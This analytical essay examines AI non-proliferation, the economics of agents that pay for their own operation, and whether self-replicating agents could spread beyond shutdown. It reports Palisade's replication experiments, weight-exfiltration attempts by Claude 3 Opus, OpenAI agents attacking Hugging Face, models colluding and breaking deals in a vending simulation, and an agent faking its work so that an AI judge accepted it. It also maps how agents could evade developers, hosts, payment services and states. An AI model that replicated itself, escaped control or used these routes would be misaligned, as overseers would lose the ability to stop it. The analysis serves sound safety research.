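Restricting compute differs from restricting uranium because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't fall much each year. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, then after four years a model as good as Kimi K2.5 would need 1/81 of the compute, and the 750 chips that now need seven months to train one could do it in less than three days. A government that wanted to keep restricting the same ability would have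 to lower its compute limit every year, until it was monitoring small businesses and eventually people's homes.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject non-proliferation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and want governments to build resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from harm. They argue that relying on a few companies to keep control concentrates power and fails badly once a model leaks. They would put more of the defences where attacks do damage. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email provider can check the message for signs of fraud when it arrives.

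Such defences work whether the attacker used a stolen model, a downloaded one or none at all. Woodward and Rogoyski provide some support for this, finding that AI-assisted attacks had so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords, which an organisation can fix without an advanced model. The International Center for Law & Economics also wants defensive AI tools to spread widely and would drop export controls that don't work.

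But resilience takes time and money, and some organisations, such as hospitals with old equipment, have little of either. A vaccine for a new virus might come too late, however well a government had prepared. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is much less reassuring if AI abilities advance faster than they expect.

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between a frontier model gaining an ability and that ability becoming widely available. Governments and companies have that long to study the danger and strengthen the defences most likely to need it. Preparing in this way is more realistic than trying to stop the spread permanently.

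A buffer helps only if people use it to prepare, and even then it may be too short. The recent lag of about four to eight months might be long enough to fix a software flaw, but not to develop a vaccine and distribute it worldwide. The public may also not learn of an ability until the developer releases the model, and by then a competitor could be close behind.

A government can follow Toner's approach and keep chip controls. If the controls delay a follower by a few months, defenders gain those months too, though the government would have to decide in advance how it wants that time used. The case for holding abilities back is stronger in biology, where defences take longest to build, and it supports at least testing a model before anyone publishes its weights.

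The June release of Mythos 5 to named partners was a small example of using a buffer. It let some American infrastructure operators use a strong model to find their own weaknesses while most of the world had no access to it. Power companies in allied countries face many of the same attackers but weren't among the partners. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want those countries to negotiate guaranteed access so that their defenders can prepare too.

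## What an agent needs to pay for its own operation

Chip controls, account bans and pre-release reviews all act on whoever pays to run a model. When that person runs out of money or loses interest, the agent normally stops. A self-sustaining agent would get the money itself, so it could keep running after the person who launched it had abandoned it or died.

### Earning money, escaping control and disobeying

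An agent can earn its costs, be impossible for its developer to stop, or act against human wishes, and it can have any one of these properties without the other two. People often assume that an agent with the first property also has the others.

Suppose a blogger sets up an agent that uses Claude and pays for itself by earning more than Claude's answers cost. Anthropic can still close the account, and the blogger is presumably happy with the agent. If a company runs an agent on Kimi K3 on its own servers, Moonshot can't stop it, but the company pays the bills and can switch it off. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 acted against OpenAI's wishes, but they earned nothing, and OpenAI could stop the tests they were running in.

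An agent that pays for itself and runs beyond any developer's reach may still be perfectly obedient to its owner, as when a spammer launches one to send spam and it does. Its income still matters to control, because cutting off the funds is one of the simplest ways to stop a piece of software, and that doesn't work on an agent that earns its own money.

### Four levels of independence

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does more than pay its own bills. It works without real-time human oversight and obtains enough resources to run without a fixed sponsor. It can also move or copy itself between machines, so that no single organisation can easily shut it down, and it adapts its methods to changing conditions. The paper assumes that the agent keeps the goal its builder gave it, such as making money, so even this agent needn't be disobedient.

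They divide the way there into four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What stops it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Carries out long tasks with tools, using accounts, compute and money that a person supplies | Ending the program or cancelling its passwords |
| 2 | Holds and spends its own money, and earns enough to cover its costs | Shutting down the machine or account it depends on |
| 3 | Sets up copies of itself on new machines | Removing copies faster than it makes them |
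| 4 | Also rewrites its own strategies, tools and code as conditions change | No single organisation can do it alone |

An agent becomes self-sustaining at Level 2. It is still easy to stop, because it runs on one host or through one account, and having money won't keep it running if the host shuts it down.

Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents a "near-term possibility" and argue that the technology for every level already exists, including digital wallets, rented servers, paid online work and software that updates itself. But parts that work separately may not work together for months with nobody fixing them, and Qu and colleagues acknowledge that there is only limited evidence that agents can support themselves over long periods. Copying itself doesn't help an agent that can't pay for the copies, so the economics of Level 2 come first.

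### The break-even condition

An agent can fund itself if its expected revenue at least equals its costs:

$$\mathbb{E}[R]\geq C$$

The revenue $R$ and the cost $C$ cover the same period, such as a month, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible outcomes. The cost includes inference, outside tools, rented servers and storage, transaction fees, and spending on failed attempts.

Suppose an agent rents one GPU at an assumed $1.50 an hour and never turns it off. Over a 30-day month (720 hours), the GPU costs $1,080. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At that rate, it would earn about $857 a month, $223 less than the GPU costs. To break even, it would need a GPU that costs about $1.19 an hour or less, before paying for any tools or transaction fees.

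The $200 figure is shaky because it comes from a LinkedIn post by the agent's builder and covers a single week. It also works out to roughly ten cents a post, and a platform might well stop paying for thousands of blog posts. The example still shows how small a change can turn a loss into a profit or the reverse.

| Case | Monthly revenue | GPU cost | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPU at $1.50 an hour | $857 | $1,080 | −$223 |
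| GPU at $3.00 an hour | $857 | $2,160 | −$1,303 |
| GPU at $1.00 an hour | $857 | $720 | +$137 |
| GPU at $1.00, and a fifth of the income lost to extra errors | $686 | $720 | −$34 |
| GPU at $1.00, and pay per post down 13% | $746 | $720 | +$26 |
| GPU at $1.00, with both the errors and the lower pay | $597 | $720 | −$123 |

MiniMax claims its M2.5 model costs roughly a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reported that contracts for generative AI and creative production on Upwork, a large marketplace for freelance work, rose 90% in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, while the average income from each contract fell 13%.

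Agents are more likely to fail at longer tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time. Real agents catch some of their mistakes but build on others without noticing, which Qu and colleagues consider a central obstacle to earning money.

A stronger model makes fewer errors but costs more. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put the price of an agent running on OpenAI's flagship at under $6 an hour. Running one continuously at close to that price would cost over $4,000 a month, so the agent would need much more valuable work than writing blog posts worth ten cents each.

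### Living on savings

An agent that fails to break even doesn't stop straight away. If it starts with a balance $B$ and loses $C-R$ a month, it lasts

$$T=\frac{B}{C-R}$$

months. The blog agent loses $223 a month in the original case, so a gift of $10,000 would keep it going for about 45 months. The break-even condition is therefore a poor test of whether an agent could run for years without a sponsor. It tests whether the agent could run indefinitely.

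A windfall could pay for an agent's operation just as a gift could. Qu and colleagues mention Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. A BBC headline called it a "crypto millionaire". A million dollars would rent the $1.50-an-hour GPU for 76 years, though another chatbot couldn't count on the same luck. Qu and colleagues also point out that most such agents depend on issuing meme coins, which are joke cryptocurrencies, so their income is fragile.

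An agent could also steal what it needs, like the attacker who ran up $600,000 of model use on METR's API key. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent told only to make money might turn to spam or phishing because they pay better than honest work. They think safety training would make this less likely but wouldn't rule it out.

### Freelance work

The best measurements of what agents can earn from honest work come from the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real projects in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. Each project includes a client's brief, the files and the work a professional delivered. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the average project was worth $632.60 and took the professional 28.9 hours, which works out to about $22 an hour. Human judges compare an agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept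 it.

At the index's launch in 2025, clients would have accepted 2.5% of the best agent's projects. Almost half of the failed projects looked amateurish, and more than a third were incomplete, with videos cut short or files missing.

The newest published results are much better. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Better models explain only part of the improvement, because the testers also gave them better software, including a second agent that criticised the first one's work. The spending limit per project also rose, from $30 at launch to $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5.

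These figures allow a rough break-even test. If an attempt costs $c$ and the client accepts it with probability $s$, paying $v$ only if it is accepted, the agent at least breaks even on average when $sv\geq c$. The table assumes that the client pays the agent what the professional was paid, and nothing for rejected work.

| Model | Accepted | Spending limit per attempt | Income per attempt at the average price ($632.60) | Income per attempt at the median price ($200) |
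| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $100 | $32 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $53 | $17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $40 | $13 |

At the average price, all three are surprisingly close to breaking even, and Opus 4.8 just about does. Many attempts also cost less than the limit, because the Center for AI Safety set it high enough that most projects wouldn't reach it. But a few expensive projects raise the average price. If the agents mostly succeed on cheaper projects, the last column is more realistic, and at that price they probably lose money.

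The calculation is generous in other ways. It assumes a steady supply of clients even though the agent fails at least five times out of six, a record that would soon leave a real freelancer with terrible reviews and no work. Scale Labs also left out projects that require direct contact with the client, so the index doesn't test whether an agent can win a contract or discuss changes. Brand and Burnham (2026) similarly argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such benchmarks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that an agent can do a whole job.

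An agent would fail less often if it took only jobs in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval, where the early successes were concentrated. It could also check its work before sending it, but agents are bad at this. When the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace the human ones, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as people did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and its 3D model was crude. A client who opened the file would probably notice the crude model, but a judge that looked only at the picture would miss it.

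Newer models still make too many mistakes to work unsupervised on some ordinary office tasks. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. In a further round of tests on six models, including the successors to those two, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

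Better models might raise an agent's acceptance rate more than its income, because its customers can use the same models. Someone who wants a leaflet translated can ask a chatbot instead of hiring an agent. According to Huxiu, Upwork's management acknowledged that AI was reducing demand for contracts of $500 or less. The median project in the Remote Labor Index is within that range, at $200. Among the simple jobs that an agent could most easily do, postings for writing fell 32% in 2025 and postings for translation fell 20%.

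The agent would also compete with other agents that run the same model at the same cost. They could undercut each other until the price of their work barely covered inference. An agent with a rare skill or a loyal customer might avoid this for a while, but anyone who noticed its profits could set up a similar agent.

However, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Both companies benefit from that conclusion, though it may well be right. Larger projects would not necessarily help an agent working alone, since Huxiu reports that nearly half of the new AI projects in IT and networking require expert-level experience.

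### Shops run by models

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests agents, has a simulation called Vending-Bench 2 in which a model manages a vending machine for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with dishonest suppliers and customers who want refunds. The score is the money the model has at the end, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, and even the best models make only a small fraction of that.

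In a competitive version of the simulation, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on the same street and could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. All three models could keep a simple business running for a simulated year, which is more than the freelance results might suggest. However, selling drinks is a forgiving business, and the simulation doesn't include a landlord.

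In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and put Luna, an agent based on Claude, in charge. Luna got $100,000, a debit card and instructions to make a profit. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop has three employees and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna predicted a profit within three months, though the founders told KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that this was unlikely.

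After five months, the AI agent Luna had just over $60,000 left and had taken in about $20,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Entrepreneur wrote a month earlier that Luna was "down $62,000", but may have confused the money lost with the money left. Andon Labs owed Anthropic about $20,000 for Luna's use of Claude, so the shop's entire sales would only just have paid for the AI, even if the premises, staff and goods had been free.

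The true loss is probably bigger than the missing $40,000. If Luna added its sales to the budget, it spent just under $60,000 in five months. Rent and Claude would take up $57,500 of that, leaving about $2,500 for three people's wages and all the stock. That isn't plausible, so Andon Labs must have paid some of these costs separately.

Some of Luna's mistakes were expensive. It priced a $25 book at $48, and it approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. Other mistakes would matter more if nobody were supervising the agent. Luna wrote an attendance policy, then lost track of it while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports that Luna recommended dismissing the employee only after Andon Labs told it to look up the policy.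 Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson sees this as a persistent weakness, since agents often fail to act unless prompted.

An agent would find it hard to support itself by running a shop at San Francisco rents, and would choose a cheaper business. Andon Labs has also had agents running real vending machines in the offices of AI companies, seven of them by August 2025. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), people restock the machines for a fee if an agent asks. An agent can therefore buy physical help, but every fee raises the amount it has to earn.

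### Servers that pay their own rent

An agent can make some decisions without a language model, and leaving the model out makes the agent much cheaper to keep running. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes software that rents servers, pays for them in Bitcoin and shares freely licensed videos. Every twelve hours, each server follows fixed rules to decide whether to extend its lease or pay for another server. One server costs €98 for 30 days, roughly a tenth of the assumed price of the GPU.

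In tests, the real program ran on copies of its surroundings. A private network replaced Bitcoin, and a mock marketplace with the same interface replaced SporeStack, a company that rents out servers for cryptocurrency. In one test, the program started with €10,000 and no income. It expanded to 33 servers, and the last one expired on day 153. The money ran out quickly because of this expansion, since the same amount would have kept a single server running for more than eight years.

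In the other test, the servers received income and kept going for 510 simulated days, until the computer running the simulation crashed. The experimenters supplied that income themselves and set it at ten times the rent, partly because the overloaded test network lost about half of the payments. The result shows that the program can handle money correctly, but the test did not examine whether anyone would pay.

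Customers probably wouldn't pay an agent for ordinary storage. Dogariu and Pouwelse put the cost at €241 a month per terabyte, about ten times the commercial rate. The likely customers are people with material that companies refuse to host, and how to charge them is unsolved.

An agent that does use a language model could take the same approach. It could keep its wallet, files and fixed rules on a cheap server and buy a model's answers only when it had paid work. Its costs in a bad month would be close to €98 instead of $1,080, and money saved in a good month would last much longer.

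### How an agent can hold and spend money

An agent has no passport, so it would struggle to open a bank account. Luna can use a debit card because Andon Labs stands behind it. Andon Labs is also the shop's legal employer and helped with the permits, so a great deal of Luna's independence depends on a company that could withdraw its support at any time. (Luna once offered to send an employee money through Venmo, a payment app, without having a Venmo account.)

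Cryptocurrency avoids the identity problem. Whoever has the secret key to a wallet can spend what is in it, and a program can store a key as easily as a person can. Nobody can disable the wallet through the payment network. Qu and colleagues list both services that accept cryptocurrency for model access, including OpenRouter, and new systems that let software make payments, such as x402 and Google's AP2. SporeStack rents out servers without asking for even an email address.

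Receiving money may be harder for an agent than spending it. Most people who want a logo or a translation pay in ordinary currency through a marketplace, and the marketplace pays a person or a company. An agent could serve only customers who pay in cryptocurrency, but there are far fewer of them. It could also have a person collect the money, but that person could keep it.

The builder's control also depends on the type of wallet. The builder can empty a wallet shared with the agent but can't take money back from one that only the agent controls. Qu and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the agent keeps a private wallet for its costs and sends part of any surplus to the builder. They expect the arrangements that pay the builder to appear first, which seems right, since few people will give away a profitable machine. The first self-sustaining agents will therefore probably have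 builders with a strong interest in keeping them running, and those builders may be easier to find than the agents.

### Who can cut off the model

A developer can cut off an agent that buys a closed model's answers, however much money the agent has. Testers for the Remote Labor Index had tried Fable 5 on 218 of the 240 projects when the US government suddenly restricted access in June 2026, which is why the score first appeared as 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. An agent that relied on Fable 5 to earn its income would have lost that income just as suddenly.

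The developer has to notice an agent before it can cut off the agent's access. An agent that writes blog posts sends much the same requests as a human blogger. It couldn't take a selfie for an identity check, but a person could open the account for it, or it could buy access through a reseller that accepts cryptocurrency. If it used a reseller, the developer could identify only the reseller, and might have to cut off thousands of ordinary customers to be sure of stopping the agent.

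Closing the account cuts the agent off from the developer's model but doesn't delete the agent. Its wallet, stored instructions and customer list are somewhere else, and it can switch to another company's model if its software allows it. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months, so an agent that had to fall back on a model several months older could lose most of its income. Open-weight models have recently been about four to eight months behind, although Scale Labs lists no result showing how Kimi K3 does on this work.

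An agent that runs on downloaded weights, such as K3's, doesn't depend on a developer, but running the model itself is expensive. K3's weights alone fill 20 H100 chips, which at $1.50 an hour each would cost $21,600 a month, about 25 times what the blog agent would earn. A hosting company can offer K3 far more cheaply because many customers share the same chips, but it can also refuse to serve the agent. To run its own model on a single GPU, the agent would have to choose a much smaller one, which would probably make more mistakes and earn less.

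For now, the agents most able to cover their own operating costs are those a developer can most easily cut off. That could change as small models improve. In 2025, models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier models of a year earlier. If that pace holds, a single GPU will eventually run a model that can do today's paid work. It is less certain that anyone will still pay for that work, because everyone else will be able to run the same model.

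## Whether self-sustaining agents could spread and be shut down

An agent that earns enough to rent the one machine it runs on is still easy to stop. Replication, in which an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine, makes this much harder, because getting rid of the agent then means removing copies faster than the remaining ones make more.

### When copies multiply

Suppose $N$ copies are running. Each sets up $a$ new copies a month on average, and copies disappear at a rate of $b$ a month for each one running. The number of copies then changes at the rate

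$$\frac{dN}{dt}=(a-b)N$$

and a population that starts at $N_0$ reaches $N_0e^{(a-b)t}$ after $t$ months. If $a$ is 0.6 and $b$ is 0.5, the number doubles every $\ln 2/0.1$ months, or about seven. If the two values change places, it halves in the same time.

A copy can disappear because a hosting company closes its account, the owner of a hacked computer wipes it, or the program crashes with nobody to repair it. A copy that earns less than it costs to run also disappears once its money runs out.

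| New copies a month ($a$) | Removals a month ($b$) | Change | 100 copies become, after a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | Doubles in 6.9 months | 332 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | Halves in 6.9 months | 30 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | Doubles in 2.3 months | 3,660 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | Halves in 1.2 months | Probably none |

These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured real ones. But they show that defenders don't have to find every copy at once. If $a$ is 0.6, raising the removal rate from 0.5 to 0.7 turns growth into decline, though the last copies might survive for years.

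Luck matters a lot while there are few copies. If each copy's fate is independent of the others', a population that starts with $N_0$ copies can die out even when $a$ is greater than $b$, with probability $(b/a)^{N_0}$. With $a$ at 0.6 and $b$ at 0.5, a single copy and all its descendants disappear 83% of the time. The chance falls to 16% with ten starting copies and about 1% with 25, so acting early is more effective.

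In practice, copies of an agent don't survive or spread independently of each other. A hosting company might remove fifty copies in a second by closing one customer's account, and an agent might gain fifty in a day by exploiting a newly discovered flaw in common software.

### What the replication tests left out

A model needs several skills to replicate itself, and the UK's AISI built a benchmark called RepliBench to test them separately. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining computing power and a model's weights, installing the model and keeping it running. One task requires a model to buy computing power from a cloud company.

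*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups. This standard is generous, since a model that succeeds in only 7% of independent attempts would meet it.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives later results for 11 of the groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60%. Models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves and keeping their access. The tasks were simplified versions of the real ones, and a real agent would also have to complete them in sequence without anyone noticing. If an agent had an independent 60% chance of completing each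 of four stages, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested fewer skills, but in combination. Their agent, which ran on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-32B, produced a working copy of itself in 70% of attempts. But they had given it direct access to the machine it copied itself to, so it didn't have to rent the machine, break into it or hide from its owner.

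Uuk and colleagues graded the original RepliBench study as weak evidence against autonomous replication and the Fudan study as weak evidence for it. Under their rules, such a conflict makes the overall grade "speculative". But the two studies don't contradict each other much, because in 2025 an agent could plausibly copy itself onto a machine somebody gave it and still be unable to get one by itself.

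Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, tested part of that missing step in 2026, after the period Uuk and colleagues covered. They told an agent to break into another machine, install a model and the agent's software on it, and start the copy. They counted a run as a success only if the copy answered requests.

The targets were deliberately weak. Each had one flaw that was easy to exploit and none of the defences a company would normally use, and the agent knew its target's address in advance. The login details it needed were also easier to find than on most real systems.

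| Model doing the work | Weights it copied | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |

Opus 4.6 did best, but it installed a copy of Alibaba's Qwen instead of itself, because it ran on Anthropic's servers and had no access to its own weights. If the new copy attacked another machine, it would do so with Qwen's abilities. The Qwen models did copy themselves, and Qwen3.6-27B needed only one A100, an older Nvidia chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent.

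The results only weakly support Air and colleagues' conclusion that this small model already matches GPT-5.4, because GPT-5.4 had to install a much larger model and used different agent software. With so few runs, the true success rate for either model could be anywhere from just over 20% to almost 50%. The evidence of improvement within each company's models is more convincing. On the same task, Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of runs, Opus 4.5 in 16% and Opus 4.6 in 81%, and all three were released within nine months.

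Breaking into the weak targets was often easier than getting a copied model to work. Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in every run it didn't refuse, but usually failed to produce a working copy. Qwen3.5-122B gained control in 64% of the runs it didn't refuse and produced a working copy in 19%. Many failures came from slow file transfers or from the agent running out of room to keep track of its work. Better agent software might fix these problems even if the model didn't improve.

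Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single instruction. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy set up another in Finland, and the Finnish copy set up one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, although the experimenters had prepared the machines and told each copy where to find the next machine.

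A low success rate wouldn't necessarily stop an agent from spreading. Qwen3.5-122B produced a responding copy in 6% of runs when each new copy had to launch the next attack itself. At that rate, an agent would need about 17 attempts for each success, and it could keep trying if failed attempts used few resources and nobody noticed them.

Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up. Companies took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant that Air and colleagues cite. If defenders removed half of all copies within ten days, $b$ would be about 2.1 a month, so each copy would have to set up more than two others a month for the population to grow. Because copying is so quick, growth would depend almost entirely on finding suitable machines.

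Air and colleagues think finding a suitable computer is probably the main bottleneck, but they didn't test this. The agent would need a computer that it could reach and break into, with a powerful enough GPU and room for the weights, which take up about 119 gigabytes for Qwen3.5-122B. Few computers on the internet meet these requirements, and the owners of expensive AI chips have good reasons to monitor their use.

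### Whether an agent would try

Palisade's agents replicated because people told them to. By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously in its tests, even as models became better at replicating.

Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights out of the company in 35 to 80% of trials. The experimenters had first trained it on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, it tried in 0.5% of trials. Uuk and colleagues warn that the model may have been playing a role or following what it took to be instructions.

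In another study that Air and colleagues cite, more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of machines. Human engineers also start more copies of a program when a service is overloaded, so a model might do the same without any wish to survive or escape.

Air and colleagues still expect agents to become more inclined to replicate. Developers are training agents to pursue goals over longer periods, and an agent can get more done if nobody shuts it down and it has more computing power. This is a reason to watch for replication, but it doesn't show that training will produce a lasting drive to replicate, since an agent could also learn to finish its task and stop.

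An agent doesn't need such a drive if its builder wants it to spread. Dogariu and Pouwelse's file-sharing servers multiplied because they followed a rule to rent more machines when they had the money. A spammer could give an AI agent the same rule. Qwen3.5-122B refused Palisade's instructions in 62% of the first set of runs, but the wording affected how often it refused, and anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

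Anthropic and OpenAI have both given self-replication less weight in their safety policies, according to Air and colleagues. Anthropic first treated the ability as a trigger for stronger safeguards, then as a checkpoint, and in February 2026 dropped it from the list of abilities that require those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether a model can be released. A developer could now find that a new model is good at replicating itself without having to delay the release for that reason, though these changes don't mean that either company thinks replication is impossible.

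### METR's argument and the obstacles

In 2024 Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR described the threat of "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources, copy themselves and evade shutdown with no human in charge. They argued that no decisive barrier prevents large populations of such agents. This is compatible with strong obstacles that would slow a population's growth considerably.

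The supply of GPUs is one limit on the spread of self-sustaining agents. Agents can get GPUs only from companies that would usually prefer a large, reliable customer, and those companies could start checking customers more carefully once they knew about the problem. Agents that each ran their own copy of Kimi K3 would need a lot of expensive hardware. But a copy of Qwen3.6-27B needs only one GPU, and a request to rent a single GPU looks ordinary.

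Identity checks would stop some agents from renting machines or opening accounts. But an agent that fails one provider's check can try another, so the checks are only as effective as those of the least careful provider. Some hosts, such as SporeStack, don't check identity at all, though an agent would still need to find one that rents out GPUs. Some RepliBench tasks involve passing financial identity checks, and models have been improving on the benchmark overall.

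Defenders will usually have stronger models than an agent that has escaped every developer's control, because such an agent would probably run on open weights, which lag behind the best closed models. This advantage should help large technology companies find intruders and fix flaws. It won't help an organisation that never installs the fixes, and Hugging Face found in July that a closed model's safeguards can hinder defenders too.

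Agents with the same skills also compete for customers, so each new copy makes the others slightly poorer. This can be added to the population condition by letting the rate of new copies fall as the population grows:

$$a(N)=a_0\left(1-\frac{N}{K}\right)$$

Here $a_0$ is the rate when there are few copies, and $K$ is the number at which the agents have no machines or money left for new ones. The population stops growing when $a(N)=b$, at

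$$N=K\left(1-\frac{b}{a_0}\right)$$

Suppose there are enough machines and customers for 60,000 copies. If $a_0$ is 0.6 and $b$ is 0.5, the population levels off at 10,000. If defenders remove copies less often, so that $b$ is 0.3, it levels off at 30,000. Better defences can therefore keep a population much smaller even when they fail to eliminate it. An agent that steals its money or computing power competes less with honest businesses, but the theft gives victims and police a reason to look for it.

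METR's conclusion could be right even if such a population never appears. Showing that one will appear would require evidence that copies can multiply faster than all these obstacles together remove them. Palisade's experiments don't provide that evidence, because nobody was trying to remove the copies and the agents were given their targets.

More recently, in 2026, METR examined whether AI systems could already start unauthorised deployments inside the companies that build them, as 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes. That is a different question from whether a large population of agents could sustain itself outside those companies, where the agents would have to find their own machines and money.

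### Who could stop the copies

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that no single button can turn off AI. Companies are instead working on layers of defence that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they use. If an agent ran outside its developer's systems, those layers would belong to several organisations.

| Who | What they can do | What they can't reach |
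| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Close accounts and stop agents on its own machines | Copies that run on downloaded or stolen weights |
| Cloud host | Switch off machines it rents out | Copies at other hosts or on hacked machines elsewhere |
| Payment service | Freeze cards and accounts | A cryptocurrency wallet that only the agent controls |
| Network operator | Block a machine's traffic | A program that keeps running without a connection |
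| State | Order companies to act, seize machines or cut their power | Machines in countries that won't cooperate |

An agent that pays to use a model on the developer's servers, such as Claude, is easy to copy because only its instructions, files and software have to move. Anthropic may be able to stop a thousand such copies within hours by cutting off their access to Claude, as long as it can identify them. Copying an agent together with its model's weights is slower and takes better hardware, but the new copy doesn't depend on the developer.

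A cloud host can stop a copy of an agent without knowing which model the agent runs on. The host can see who pays, how heavily the chips are used and how much data leaves. Air and colleagues list large file transfers and unusual GPU use among the signs of replication. But AI companies move large models between machines every day, so a host that blocked all such activity would lose legitimate customers.

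A payment service can sometimes slow an agent even if it can't stop it. To pay in ordinary money, an agent needs an exchange to convert its cryptocurrency, and the exchange can refuse. The agent could instead use only hosts that accept cryptocurrency, but it would then have fewer places to run.

Network operators can isolate a machine even when they can't reach its owner. That would immediately disable an agent whose model runs on someone else's server. An agent with its model weights on the isolated machine would keep running, but it couldn't earn money, pay rent or spread until it reconnected.

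A state has the widest reach because it can require everyone else in the table to act, but only within its jurisdiction. It could also send people to a data centre to switch off the power. If there were copies in Canada, Finland and India, a state would need help from other governments, which could take much longer than the 2 hours and 41 minutes Palisade's agent took to spread between those countries.

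Removing most of an agent's copies can fail to stop it from spreading. Suppose 90 of its 100 copies run at hosts that respond to complaints and the other ten run at a host that ignores them. The responsive hosts could remove their 90 copies in a day. If each remaining copy sets up new ones at a rate of 0.6 a month and copies disappear at a rate of 0.2 a month, there will be 100 again in less than six months, most of them probably at hosts that ignore complaints.

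All of these organisations also need to know that there is something to stop. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, 2026, but OpenAI's technical report on the incident states that the company only worked out on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. If it had known sooner, it could have stopped them at any time that week. It could still act when it found out because the agents were running on its own machines. If they had spread to rented and hacked machines, identifying them would not have been enough to stop them.

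Governments would have the same difficulty in a bigger attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI had spread as widely as the scenario supposed. Their pessimism reflects how the scenario was written more than how likely it is, but the disagreement over attribution seems realistic.

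### Last-resort measures

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity. It covers setting off nuclear explosions to damage electronics, shutting down the internet, and using AI tools to attack the rogue AI.

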